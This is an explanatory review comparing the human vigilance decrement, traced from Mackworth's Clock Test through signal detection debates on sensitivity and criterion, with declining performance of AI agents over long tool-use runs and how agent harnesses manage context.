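# Vigilance decrement in people and declining performance in AI agents on long runs

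## A person on watch and an AI agent on a long run

People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s. AI agents, language models that work through a task by using tools, often do worse on long tasks than on short ones. Some researchers now describe that decline in human terms such as "fatigue" and "aging". These words imply that the same thing happens to people and agents, which may or may not be true.

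The human case goes back to British radar observers in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the blip of a German submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, recounts that these observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated but still missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he found the same decline in a laboratory version of the watch. An operator in the second hour is probably well past the steepest part of the decline, even though the screen looks much as it did at the start and a blip is no harder to see.

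A run of 400 tool calls (requests to run a command, open a file or search the web) is not unusual for a coding agent. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an average of 154 turns per problem for one model on a set of software-engineering tasks. Moonshot AI's announcement of its model *Kimi K2.6* describes a single run of more than 4,000 tool calls over 12 hours that ended in much faster software. Moonshot chose that example, so it shows that such runs can succeed but is little evidence of how often they do. At the other extreme, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models and found that on a tool-use task every one of them fell from near-perfect success to near zero within sixteen steps. Step counts from different tasks are clearly not comparable. The signs of trouble late in a run resemble tiredness in a person. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey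 of agent failures, cites tool logs in which coding agents increasingly reopened files they had already processed and repeated calls that had already failed.

### Vigilance, arousal and alertness

Vigilance is watching for rare but important signals over a long period. The vigilance decrement is a decline in how often people detect these signals, or how quickly they respond to them, as the watch goes on. "Time-on-task effect" is a broader term for any change in performance caused by how long someone has been doing a task. A proofreader who misses more misprints on page 90 than on page 5 may be showing a time-on-task effect, and so may a typist who speeds up over the first ten minutes.

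Researchers have often used "vigilance" interchangeably with "arousal" and "alertness", but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three. Arousal is a physiological state of readiness to react, ranging from sleep to over-excitement, and alertness is the psychological side of that readiness. Unlike either of these, vigilance is directed at something specific, such as blips on a screen. Too little or too much arousal impairs performance on watch, but a person can be wide awake and still miss the signal. Hemmerich and colleagues therefore treat the decrement as a failure to keep attention on the thing watched rather than equating it with growing sleepy.

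Hemmerich and colleagues also distinguish vigilance from sustained attention by intensity. Driving down a long, empty highway calls for vigilance because almost nothing needs a response, while driving through a city at rush hour calls for sustained attention because something always does. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats them as synonyms, and Mackworth's definition of vigilance, a "psychological readiness to perceive and respond", is closer to what Hemmerich and colleagues call alertness.

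The distinction matters for the comparison because most agents have steady work. An agent that repairs software has something to do at every step and is not waiting for a rare event. The closest case to a radar watch in Moonshot's announcement is an agent that spent five days on monitoring and incident response for one of the company's own teams. For an ordinary coding agent, the fair human comparison is with time-on-task effects in general. The vigilance decrement is one well-studied example of these effects, and some of its features may not apply even to other kinds of human work.

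### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools and reading the results. A run, also called a trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at a task, from first step to last. The context is the text the model reads before each output: instructions, past actions, tool results and its own earlier words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, called the harness, does everything except produce the model's output.

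1. The harness assembles the context. At the start this holds the standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the machine and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and writes its output, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The output contains either a final message to the user or a tool call.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out and collects the result.
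4. The harness appends the call and the result to the context, and queries the model again.

Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first output contains reasoning and a command to print the file. The harness runs the command, then adds the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the end of the context. The model then processes the whole context and generates its next output. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call.

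Each step's context begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the context grows with every step. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the harness sends one portion at the first step, two at the second and *n* at the *n*th, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions, or 80,200 over 400 steps. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching the computation for unchanged text, which is a reason to leave earlier text alone. Some providers also require that it be left alone. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that a request can fail if they alter an earlier message and then send back the model's saved reasoning, and it tells them to put new instructions in the newest turn. A mistake made at step 30 is therefore normally still in the context at step 400.

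The context cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the context passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and continues from there.

OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes an option that lets the model keep working while a slow lookup runs, with the result arriving in a later request. This changes the order in which text enters the context, but the model still learns what the tool returned only from the context.

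### What carries over from one step to the next

Bolin describes Codex's requests as "stateless". The harness sends the whole conversation with each request instead of relying on the server to store it. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns a context into an output, normally stay the same throughout a run.

That leaves three things that can differ between step 1 and step 400: the context, the files the agent has stored, and the state of the environment. Stored files, such as a plan or notes, affect the model only when their contents come back into the context. In the environment, the code may have changed through many edits, a test database may be full of leftover data, and someone else may have updated a web page.

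Write θ for the weights, *c* for the context and *a* for the output. The model supplies a probability for every possible output,

*p*(*a* | *c*; θ),

and the system draws one output according to those probabilities. The expression has no term for the number of steps taken or for the time of day. With the same settings, the same context gives the same output probabilities whether the run has lasted a minute or a day, apart from small numerical differences in how the hardware does the sums. Two draws may still differ, as two rolls of one die may. The cache does not alter this, since what it holds follows from the text and the weights.

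Suppose an engineer copies everything the model would read at the 400th call and gives it to another copy of the same model that has done none of the work. If the files and the environment are also the same, the second copy is exactly as likely to make a mistake as the first. No one can do this with a radar operator. A rested colleague who takes over and reads the log will know what the operator knew but will still be a different observer, because two hours of watching also changed the operator.

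Agents can still get worse over a long run, but only because of something in the context, the files or the environment. By the 400th call, the context may hold hundreds of tool results, several abandoned plans and the agent's own mistakes. Models tend to make more errors when they can read their earlier ones, an effect known as self-conditioning. An engineer can inspect nearly all of the context, files and environment. The exceptions include the encrypted record of the model's reasoning and the encrypted part of a compacted context, which Codex passes back to the server but cannot read.

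For an agent, clock time can also differ greatly from time spent working. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) follows a stock-ordering agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places an order and then waits three weeks for the goods. The run lasts most of a month, but the agent works only in short bursts. The environment can change while the agent waits, since a supplier may raise its price, but the model neither gets bored nor rests. "Late in the run" can therefore mean after many hours, many steps or a great deal of text, and for an agent these can vary independently. For a person watching a steady radar display, the number of sweeps increases with the minutes on watch.

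The argument from fixed weights fails for some systems, such as those that update their weights as they work by training on their own recent experience. In these systems, the same context can give different probabilities on Tuesday than it gave on Monday.

Other systems leave the weights unchanged but keep a memory across sessions, so a new task does not start clean. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested 10 such memory systems with 6 models, in 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, and found that accuracy trended downward overall. They distinguish four causes. Summaries drop details that later turn out to matter; similar entries accumulate and crowd out the right one; facts change and the agent gives the old version; and when an operator replaces the model that maintains the memory, the memory can lose facts it had kept. Stored memory still has to enter the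 context before the model can use it, so the formula holds for each call. But we can no longer assume that starting a new run clears away the effects of the old one.

### Shape, cause and remedy

A person's decline on watch and an agent's decline on a long run could have similar shapes, causes or remedies. Writers on the subject easily confuse these similarities, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

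The two declines are alike in shape if the curves match when performance is plotted against the length of the watch or run. People's performance tends to drop quickly and then level out. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many vigilance tasks the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes after the start, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In the benchmark of coding agents that *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites, the decline instead sped up as the conversation grew. This contrast is weak evidence about how the two declines compare, and a match would be too, because the human studies plot the share of signals detected against minutes, while agent studies often plot the share of whole tasks completed against steps or tokens. Hemmerich and colleagues also point out that the smooth human curve appears in group data and that individual people seldom follow it.

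Even if an AI agent's performance fell along the same curve as a person's, the cause would still be open. The decline in people already has two nearly opposite explanations. In the overload account, watching uses up limited mental resources, while in the underload account, monotony lets attention drift from the task. Using the word "fatigue" for both people and models doesn't settle the cause either. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) defines fatigue in a language model as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability over a long stretch of output, and tracks it through signs such as drift from the original instructions and repetitive, overconfident text. Because this definition is based on symptoms, a model can meet it without anything inside the model resembling what happens in a tired person.

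Whether the declines in people and AI agents could have a common cause depends partly on why people decline. If people get worse because they use something up, a common cause would require that a long run also use something up. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests, as one possible reason for missed signals, that people learn during the watch to expect few of them. If that partly explains the human decline, a common cause would require that a model learn the same thing from a long, uneventful context.

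The two problems are alike in remedy if the same sort of treatment helps both. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that people recover fully after a pause in the watch. A pause alone doesn't help an agent, because its context stays the same. The closest equivalent is a reset, in which the agent continues the task in a new context that holds only selected information. Even if resets worked as reliably as rest, that would not make the causes the same. Similar failures can also need different treatments. Zhu and colleagues found that the same wrong answer could need different repairs, depending on whether the memory had lost the fact, failed to retrieve it, or supplied it to a model that then misused it.

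A remedy can be good evidence about a cause when it changes only one thing, but rest breaks and resets each change several. A break relieves monotony and also gives any spent resource time to recover, so its success fits the overload and underload accounts equally well. A reset shortens the agent's context and also removes its earlier mistakes.

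## The Mackworth clock and the course of the decline

Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, recounts that when operators of wartime surveillance radar failed to report targets that should have been obvious, attention turned to the operators only after checks had cleared the equipment. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be. Hemmerich and colleagues date Mackworth's commission to 1943. Arrabito, Abel and Lam (2007), in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, give 1948, but the earlier date is almost certainly right because by 1948 the war was over and Mackworth was publishing his results.

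### The clock test

Mackworth studied the conditions in which the operators worked and imitated them in a laboratory task, the Clock Test. Participants watched a six-inch black pointer move around a plain white face, one step a second. Now and then it moved twice the usual distance, and the participants' only task was to report these double jumps. Some people did this for an hour or less, but the standard watch lasted two hours.

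Arrabito and colleagues report 12 double jumps in each half-hour, at intervals of 45 seconds to 10 minutes. Shalev reports 12 in 20 minutes. Both can be right if the 12 signals came within 20 minutes and the ten-minute gap filled the rest of the half-hour. The pointer moved once a second, or about 1,800 times in a half-hour, so roughly one movement in 150 was a signal. A participant had 48 signals to detect in the whole watch.

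*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then more gradually over the rest of the session. Mackworth also found that people missed more signals over time when they listened for them, so tired eyes cannot be the whole explanation. In one condition, he added a board showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and he warned people to be on high alert and expect more signals then. The warning did not improve their performance, but a half-hour's rest restored it completely.

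Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* recounts how Brian Shackel took the test on consecutive nights without sleep in a 1952 experiment and never got worse. He counted the clicks, and when the pointer was one space ahead of his count, he knew it had jumped. Participants had 15 seconds to press the button, so he was usually still in time. Counting was hard work, but Shackel found it easier than silently watching the pointer. None of the experimenters asked how he had done it, and they couldn't have learned it from his detection score, which records only how many signals someone reported.

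### How quickly detection falls

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour, always in a known place. Detection fell in all three, but by different amounts. One group of watchers fell from about 85 percent of signals detected to about 75. Another fell from roughly 67 percent to a little above 50 over two hours, and the third fell from roughly 72 percent to a little above 50 in only 80 minutes.

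Vigilance is usually said to fall quickly and then level off, a summary that goes back to the psychologist Warren Teichner. In *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), he collected 37 studies of people watching for a simple visual signal and plotted all the results against time on watch. The points showed almost no trend. Sorting the studies by signal rate, signal duration or the number of items a watcher had to inspect per minute did not help much. He decided that the main problem was the lack of a baseline, since hardly anyone had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began. So he took each study's highest reported score in the first 30 minutes as its starting level, grouped studies with similar levels, and drew a curve through each group by eye.

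On average, these curves fell by 10 percentage points. Half of the fall came in the first 15 minutes, nearly all of it came within 35 minutes, and it was complete within an hour. Losses were much larger in many studies and smaller in about as many.

These figures are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. Teichner measured the decline from the highest score in the first half-hour. Even if scores only varied at random, lower ones would tend to follow that score, so his method could show a decline where there was none. On the other hand, many experimenters reported only one score for every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and Teichner complained that this hides the steepest part of the curve. It is hard to tell from these data which effect is larger.

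Researchers often describe the decline with an exponential curve,

*P*(*t*) = *P*∞ + (*P*₀ − *P*∞) e^(−*t*/τ),

where *t* is the time on watch, *P*₀ is the share of signals detected at the start, *P*∞ is the level at which performance settles, and τ sets how fast it gets there. Suppose a watcher starts at 85 percent, will settle at 75, and has lost half of the difference after 15 minutes, which makes τ about 22 minutes. The curve then gives 80 percent at 15 minutes, 77 at 35 and just under 76 at an hour. That is close to Teichner's description, although he placed a little more of the loss before the 35-minute mark.

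Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual people seldom follow this smooth group curve, which averaging can explain. If 20 people each catch every signal up to some moment and only half of them afterwards, and that moment comes at a different time for each person but early for most, the group average declines smoothly even though each person's performance drops suddenly. Averages over many AI agents' runs can mislead in the same way if each run goes wrong suddenly but at a different step. Many vigilance studies obscure the course of the decline further by publishing only a single average for the whole watch.

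### What makes the decline steeper or shallower

*Vigilance and Target Detection* arranges the influences on performance in a formula,

*P* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *U*, *B*, *C*),

in which *M* is the sense that receives the signal, *S* is how conspicuous the signal is, *U* is uncertainty about when and where it will come, *B* is the background of non-signals and *C* is the complexity of the task. Nobody can calculate a score from this, because *f* has no stated form, but it is a usable checklist.

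The most powerful factor on the list is probably the event rate, the number of items, signals and non-signals together, that a watcher must inspect per minute. When items come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their decline tends to be steeper. Performance suffered even when several experimenters raised the number of signals in proportion to the number of items, so the effect occurs not only because signals are rarer at faster rates. Without that adjustment, 12 signals in a half-hour would make up 8 percent of the items at 5 items a minute but little more than 1 percent at 30 a minute.

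The rhythm of the items also matters. When an item appears every 12 seconds, people can predict the gaps and look away to rest. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, so that people had to watch continuously, performance fell. AI agents usually don't face this pressure, because the harness waits for them. Teichner found no consistent effect of event rate across his 37 studies, but the studies differed in so many other ways that they could easily have hidden a real effect.

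According to a review by MITRE, an American research organisation, the wartime decline was greatest when signals were brief, weak, improbable and simple. When Corcoran and colleagues turned up the volume of a stream of sound pulses halfway through a watch, people detected more signals for the rest of it. Lengthening a signal also helps, up to about four seconds. In an experiment by Baker that Teichner re-plotted, people watched for brief pauses in the sweep of a clock hand. Their performance fell relatively little over the watch when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, and a great deal when the pauses were shorter.

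Listeners generally do better than viewers on vigilance tasks, and their performance stays steadier over time. This may be more because viewers can look away than because of hearing itself. When Hatfield and Loeb arranged a visual display so that people could not avoid seeing it, viewers performed about as well as listeners.

People also respond faster and more accurately when signals are frequent or come at regular intervals. Those who train with frequent signals keep some of this advantage later, even if signals have become rare. People do worse when they are unsure where a signal will appear, and they tend to watch the part of a display where signals have been most likely.

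These effects are mostly on how well people do overall, however, and something that lowers performance throughout a watch need not make it fall faster. Adams reports two experiments that show the difference. People almost always caught his signals, which stayed on for five seconds, so he measured how long they took to respond. In one experiment, he and Boulter had three groups of 20 people watch one display for three hours. One group saw a signal exactly every 220 seconds, while for another the gap varied from 15 seconds to 15 minutes. All three groups slowed by about the same amount. In the other experiment, they spread three displays over a wide arc. People who could not predict which display would change next were clearly slower than those who could. But the only group that slowed by a statistically significant amount over the two and a half hours could predict which display would change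 next, though not when.

Slower responses and missed signals seem to go together. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people pressed a button whenever a light flashed while also watching a clock for double steps. As the task went on, they caught fewer double steps and took longer to respond to the flashes. On average, they were best at catching double steps when they were responding quickly to the flashes.

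### Several displays at once

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether extra displays overload a watcher or keep the watcher interested. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal instead of after the usual 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Adams and his colleagues gave people up to 36 things to watch and found hardly any decline in three hours.

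In Adams's first study, six symbols representing aircraft moved slowly across a 22-inch screen. Each carried the letter G, and the signal was a change to F that lasted 20 seconds. Twelve people only reported which symbol had changed. Another twelve also had to decide whether it was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even. Both groups detected at least 96 percent of the signals, with no downward trend, and only the group with no decision to make became slower as the hours passed. A second study compared 6 symbols with 36. People were slower from the start on the crowded screen, but again only the groups with no decision to make got worse over time. Across the research programme, the slowing was nearly always less than a second.

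*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes performance in Adams's multi-source experiments as far from perfect, with signals missed. This description is hard to reconcile with the detection rates Adams reported.

Differences in how long the signals lasted probably explain part of the conflict with Jerison. Someone who looks away for ten seconds will miss a half-second blip during that time, but will only be late in reporting a change that lasts 20 seconds. Adams accepted that damaging declines occur with brief signals like those on wartime radar, and was optimistic only about complex displays with lasting signals. But signal duration cannot explain why making a decision prevented the slowing, since people watched for identical signals whether or not they made decisions.

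How experimenters divide up the watch may also affect whether they find a decline. Adams wrote in 1963 that the earlier studies with several sources, including two by Jerison and colleagues from 1957, had all found no decline. If performance drops within the first few signals and then stays low, scores averaged over long blocks will look flat, while scoring the same data signal by signal will show an unusually fast decline.

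Extra mental work does not always help. In a study by Adams and Boulter, people who had to remember the last number shown on each of four displays slowed about as much as people who only had to press a button. Loeb and colleagues later found that more demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance worsened and the decline returned. So the number of displays is a poor guide to performance. How long the signals last and what the watcher has to do about them matter more.

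Practice can also affect the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), who distinguished automatic detection, which is fast and nearly effortless, from controlled detection, which is slow and takes effort. They gave people several hundred trials of practice so that detection became automatic in some tasks. Performance stayed steady throughout the watch on those tasks and declined only on tasks that still required controlled detection.

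Repetition alone may not produce this. Adams had 12 people do the six-aircraft task for three hours a day on nine consecutive days, with a signal about once a minute, or some 1,600 signals each. They still slowed down within sessions, although the slowing did not build up from day to day. Perhaps practice can make recognising a familiar target automatic, but not searching a whole screen for it.

### Spiders, rats and dolphins

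Vigilance also declines in other animals. *The vigilance decrement* shows curves for jumping spiders and people that look strikingly alike. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline, and in an experiment with two-year-old rats, caffeine, nicotine and amphetamine each reversed the rats' decline. The review also repeats a claim that dogs trained to find explosives can search effectively for only 45 to 60 minutes before they need a rest, but its authors were not sure that anyone had tested the comparison with people.

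Dolphins are an exception to the decline. In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption*, Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012) had dolphins search for targets by echolocation, making clicks and listening for the echoes. The dolphins were still reporting targets accurately after 15 days. The researchers suggest this is possible because a dolphin sleeps with one half of its brain at a time.

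If spiders and people decline for the same reason, the cause cannot be something peculiar to people, such as daydreaming. But the reasons may differ, since a spider's responses might fade simply because it gets used to a repeated stimulus, which need not be what happens to a person. The caffeine result is somewhat better evidence of a common cause, because caffeine also makes people more alert, though a stimulant could raise performance without acting on whatever caused the decline.

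### Whether the imposed watch creates the effect

Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, argues that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by the treatment itself. On this view, people get worse because someone else has imposed the watch on them, and the effect comes more from laboratory design than from anything in ordinary life.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that in studies of automated driving, drivers became worse at detecting critical events even in realistic, safety-critical conditions, and that studies of surveillance and military monitoring had similar findings. Arrabito and colleagues also report declines among people watching for aircraft entering a defended airspace, monitoring sonar, and looking out for automation failures in a flight simulator, though they note that few such studies exist. The research itself began with submarines missed on real patrols,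 before there was any laboratory task.

This is a good answer to the claim that the decline exists only in the laboratory, but a much weaker one to the claim about imposition, because radar operators and sonar crews kept watch under orders, usually for a length of time they had not chosen. A better test would compare people who choose to keep watch with people who have to, on the same task and for the same time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better when they control the pace at which items appear. That fits Hancock's view, but people who control the pace can also slow down or pause when their attention flags, which might help even someone who never wanted to keep watch.

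## Whether people see less, report less or stop looking

A radar operator who reports fewer blips in the second hour may have become worse at telling blips from the specks around them. Or the operator may see blips as well as before but want to be surer before reporting one, or may have spent part of the hour not looking. The share of signals detected falls in each case, and for the first 15 years of vigilance research most experimenters measured little else.

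### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish seeing less from reporting less. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) introduces the theory through a yes-or-no decision about whether a signal is present. Each item gives the observer some evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but both vary, so an unusually bright speck of noise can look more like a submarine than a faint blip from a real one does. The observer sets a cutoff and says "yes" to any item with more evidence than that. A "yes" to a signal is a hit, and a "yes" to a non-signal is a false alarm.

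Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average from non-signals, in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between those two averages. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, both numbers can be worked out from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

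d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −2.05 for 2 percent. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell signals from non-signals. A positive *c* means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

An observer who detects 84 percent of signals and wrongly reports 2 percent of non-signals has a d′ of about 3.05 and a *c* of about 0.53. If the observer becomes more cautious, so that *c* rises to 0.90 while d′ stays the same, hits fall to about 73 percent and false alarms to 0.8 percent. Detection drops by 11 points, close to the average Teichner found across his 37 studies, even though the observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

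An experimenter can tell that d′ has not changed only by detecting the drop in false alarms, which is hard in a short test. If each part of the test contains 50 non-signals, one false alarm is a rate of 2 percent, and the test cannot record a rate between zero and 2 percent. An observer who makes one false alarm in each part will score 2 percent both times. The formula then gives a d′ of about 2.68 for the later part, an apparent loss of 12 percent even though d′ has not changed. Recording no false alarms does not solve the problem, because z(0) is infinite and researchers have to replace the zero with a small positive number, often the same one for every part of the test.

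The theory has no term for lapses, moments when the observer is not attending and misses even an obvious signal. Suppose our observer's d′ and *c* stay the same, but the observer doesn't look at 13 percent of the items and reports nothing for them. Hits fall to 73 percent and false alarms to 1.7 percent. The formulas then give a d′ of about 2.73 and a *c* of about 0.75, so the observer seems to have become both less sensitive and stricter. Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that people might be deciding whether to attend to the display at all, but experimenters took decades to find a good way to measure this.

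### The contradiction of 1963

Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, introduced signal detection theory to vigilance research by explaining it on a blackboard at a symposium in 1961. Until then, researchers who counted false alarms at all had tended to treat them as guesses and correct the hit rate accordingly. He told the symposium he strongly suspected that the decline during a watch came from changes in people's criteria, not in d′.

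According to *The vigilance decrement*, two pairs of researchers tested whether people see less over time or only report less, and published opposite answers in 1963. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory used both sights and sounds as signals, and concluded that people became stricter about what they reported but no less sensitive. Their experiment was an odd basis for this conclusion, since the people in it did not detect fewer signals as the watch went on. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch a clock hand that moved steadily with occasional brief pauses. They found that d′, a measure of sensitivity, fell even under forced choice. In that method people must pick which of several periods contained the signal, so reluctance to say "yes" cannot affect the score.

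Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. They showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest. After each flash, people said whether it was one of the brighter ones and whether they were sure. Confidence ratings show where several cutoffs would fall, so the estimate of d′ does not depend on a few outright false alarms. Again, they found no sign that d′ fell. They tentatively suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that demand difficult adjustments of the senses.

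Task difficulty is a poor explanation for why Mackworth and Taylor found a loss and Broadbent and Gregory did not. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss on both easy and hard versions, with d′ ranging from 3 down to 1, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. People also responded far more often in Mackworth and Taylor's study, about every 5 seconds, than in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study, where they responded once a minute or less. But frequent responding cannot be enough to cause a loss, because people in the 1965 study responded every 3.5 seconds and showed none.

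In one of Jane Mackworth's later experiments, people watched for brighter flashes among ordinary ones, and sensitivity (d′) fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In another, she compared her steadily moving clock with the jumping clock from Norman Mackworth's original test, and d′ fell only on the steadily moving one. On this evidence, the decline on Norman Mackworth's test, the most famous in the field, is not a loss of sensitivity.

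By 1977 most of the evidence favoured Broadbent. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the studies and found that people almost always came to need more evidence before reporting a signal as time passed. A fall in d′ was unlikely under typical conditions, and the statistically significant falls were about 20 percent.

### Fast events and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman sorted the published studies and found that sensitivity fell only in tasks where events came quickly and people also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He called tasks that require this comparison successive, as opposed to simultaneous tasks, in which everything needed for the judgement is present at once.

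Parasuraman's 1979 experiment tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone inside one of them. In the successive task, they heard the same tone over and over and had to notice when it was slightly louder, so they had to remember its usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, which kept the fraction of sounds that were signals the same. People rated their confidence after every sound in three 15-minute blocks.

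Hits and false alarms both fell in all four groups, as expected if people became stricter about reporting a signal. Only the group that did the successive task at the fast rate also lost sensitivity (d′). In a second experiment with pairs of lights, d′ fell when people had to notice that both lights were dimmer than usual, but not when they had to notice that one light was dimmer than the other or that a small circle had appeared in one of them.

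Memory may not be the reason. *The vigilance decrement* offers another explanation, that the brain's response to a repeated stimulus fades, along with its response to anything similar. A slightly louder tone resembles the tones before it more closely than a burst of noise containing a tone resembles a burst without one. Parasuraman's experiments fit both explanations, because the signals in his successive tasks also closely resembled the background.

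In 1995 Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis that seemed to overturn the view that losses of sensitivity were rare. They statistically combined results from 138 experimental conditions in 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first part of the watch to the last by a measure of the scatter in the scores. The average was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a loss. See and colleagues concluded that people become worse at telling signals from non-signals in many kinds of task, not only in fast successive ones.

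Their results also complicated Parasuraman's rule. Besides event rate and the type of comparison, the loss depended on whether people judged a physical property, such as brightness, or the meaning of a symbol, such as a digit. Faster events were associated with much larger losses in successive tasks about physical properties and in simultaneous tasks about symbols, and with slightly smaller losses in the other two combinations.

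A meta-analysis of this size is good evidence that measured sensitivity tends to fall, but much weaker evidence that true sensitivity does. Combining many studies averages out random error, but not an error that pushes most of them in the same direction. If false alarms were too rare to show a decline in most of the 42 studies, the average of 0.73 would include that error.

### Ducks among the dogs

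David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. When these people become stricter about reporting a signal, they make fewer hits but can hardly make fewer false alarms, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues ran a 12-minute online task in which people saw one word at a time and responded only to names of four-legged animals. One group saw these targets among names of ordinary objects. For another group, the researchers replaced some of the objects with lures, 50 names of animals without four legs, and made lures and targets equally common. People are much more likely to respond by mistake to "duck" than to "table", so the lures produced enough false alarms to measure.

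When Thomson and colleagues counted every response, both groups seemed to become stricter and less sensitive. When they compared only responses to targets and lures, people still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. The researchers concluded that there was little factual basis for treating the decrement as mainly a loss of sensitivity.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that this was premature. (This is Gabriella Hancock, not the Hancock who calls the decrement iatrogenic.) They argued that three kinds of word produce three distributions of evidence, with two possible cutoffs and three possible values of d′, so an analysis that leaves out the ordinary words does not match the task people performed. They also argued that the many ordinary words would still use up the mental resources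 people need to tell targets from lures.

Neither objection is very strong. People only had to decide whether to respond, and comparing targets with lures is a reasonable way to measure how well they told the two apart. If the ordinary words had used up the resources for telling targets from lures, that ability should have declined, but Thomson and colleagues looked for a decline and did not find one.

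Fraulini and colleagues make a stronger case about the limits of the experiment. Participants did it wherever they liked, possibly with other people around, and it was much shorter than a usual vigilance task, which lasts from half an hour to several hours. They also note that having too few false alarms distorts measures of the criterion as well as d′, so it isn't a reason to doubt only one of them. They accept that criterion shifts happen and may contribute to the decline, but maintain that sensitivity usually falls as well.

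The lure words also call for caution because this task was unlikely to reduce sensitivity. Someone who knows that a duck has two legs will presumably still know it 12 minutes later. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, makes a related criticism of several studies that used pairs of digits. People who can read the digits clearly know whether one is odd and the other even, so their errors are more likely to be guesses or slips than the result of noisy evidence. Signal detection theory does not describe such errors well, so any loss of sensitivity calculated from them may be spurious.

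Thomson and colleagues' general point has since gained better support from a task called the ANTI-Vea. People mostly report which way an arrow points, but now and then the arrow is slightly higher or lower than usual and they have to report that instead. Luna and colleagues gave this task to many people in 2021 and found a clear decline in a measure of sensitivity called A′, but only in people who began with a false-alarm rate close to zero. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues also showed that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral in either direction, even if true sensitivity stays the same. In the same simulations, a measure with a standard correction for extreme scores performed well even when false alarms were rare, so the problem does not invalidate every reported loss of sensitivity.

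### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are two numbers, and Gyles and colleagues point out that two numbers cannot settle the values of four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, how often people lapse, and how often they guess "yes" when they do. McCarley and Yamani got around this by varying the strength of the signal. If people judge items that range from obvious non-signals to obvious signals, an experimenter can plot the share of "yes" answers at each strength. The result is an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. In the version that Gyles and colleagues use,

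*P*(yes) = (1 − λ) Φ((*x* − κ)/τ) + λπ,

where *x* is the strength of the item, κ is the cutoff, τ is the noise in the person's judgement, λ is the lapse rate and π is the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

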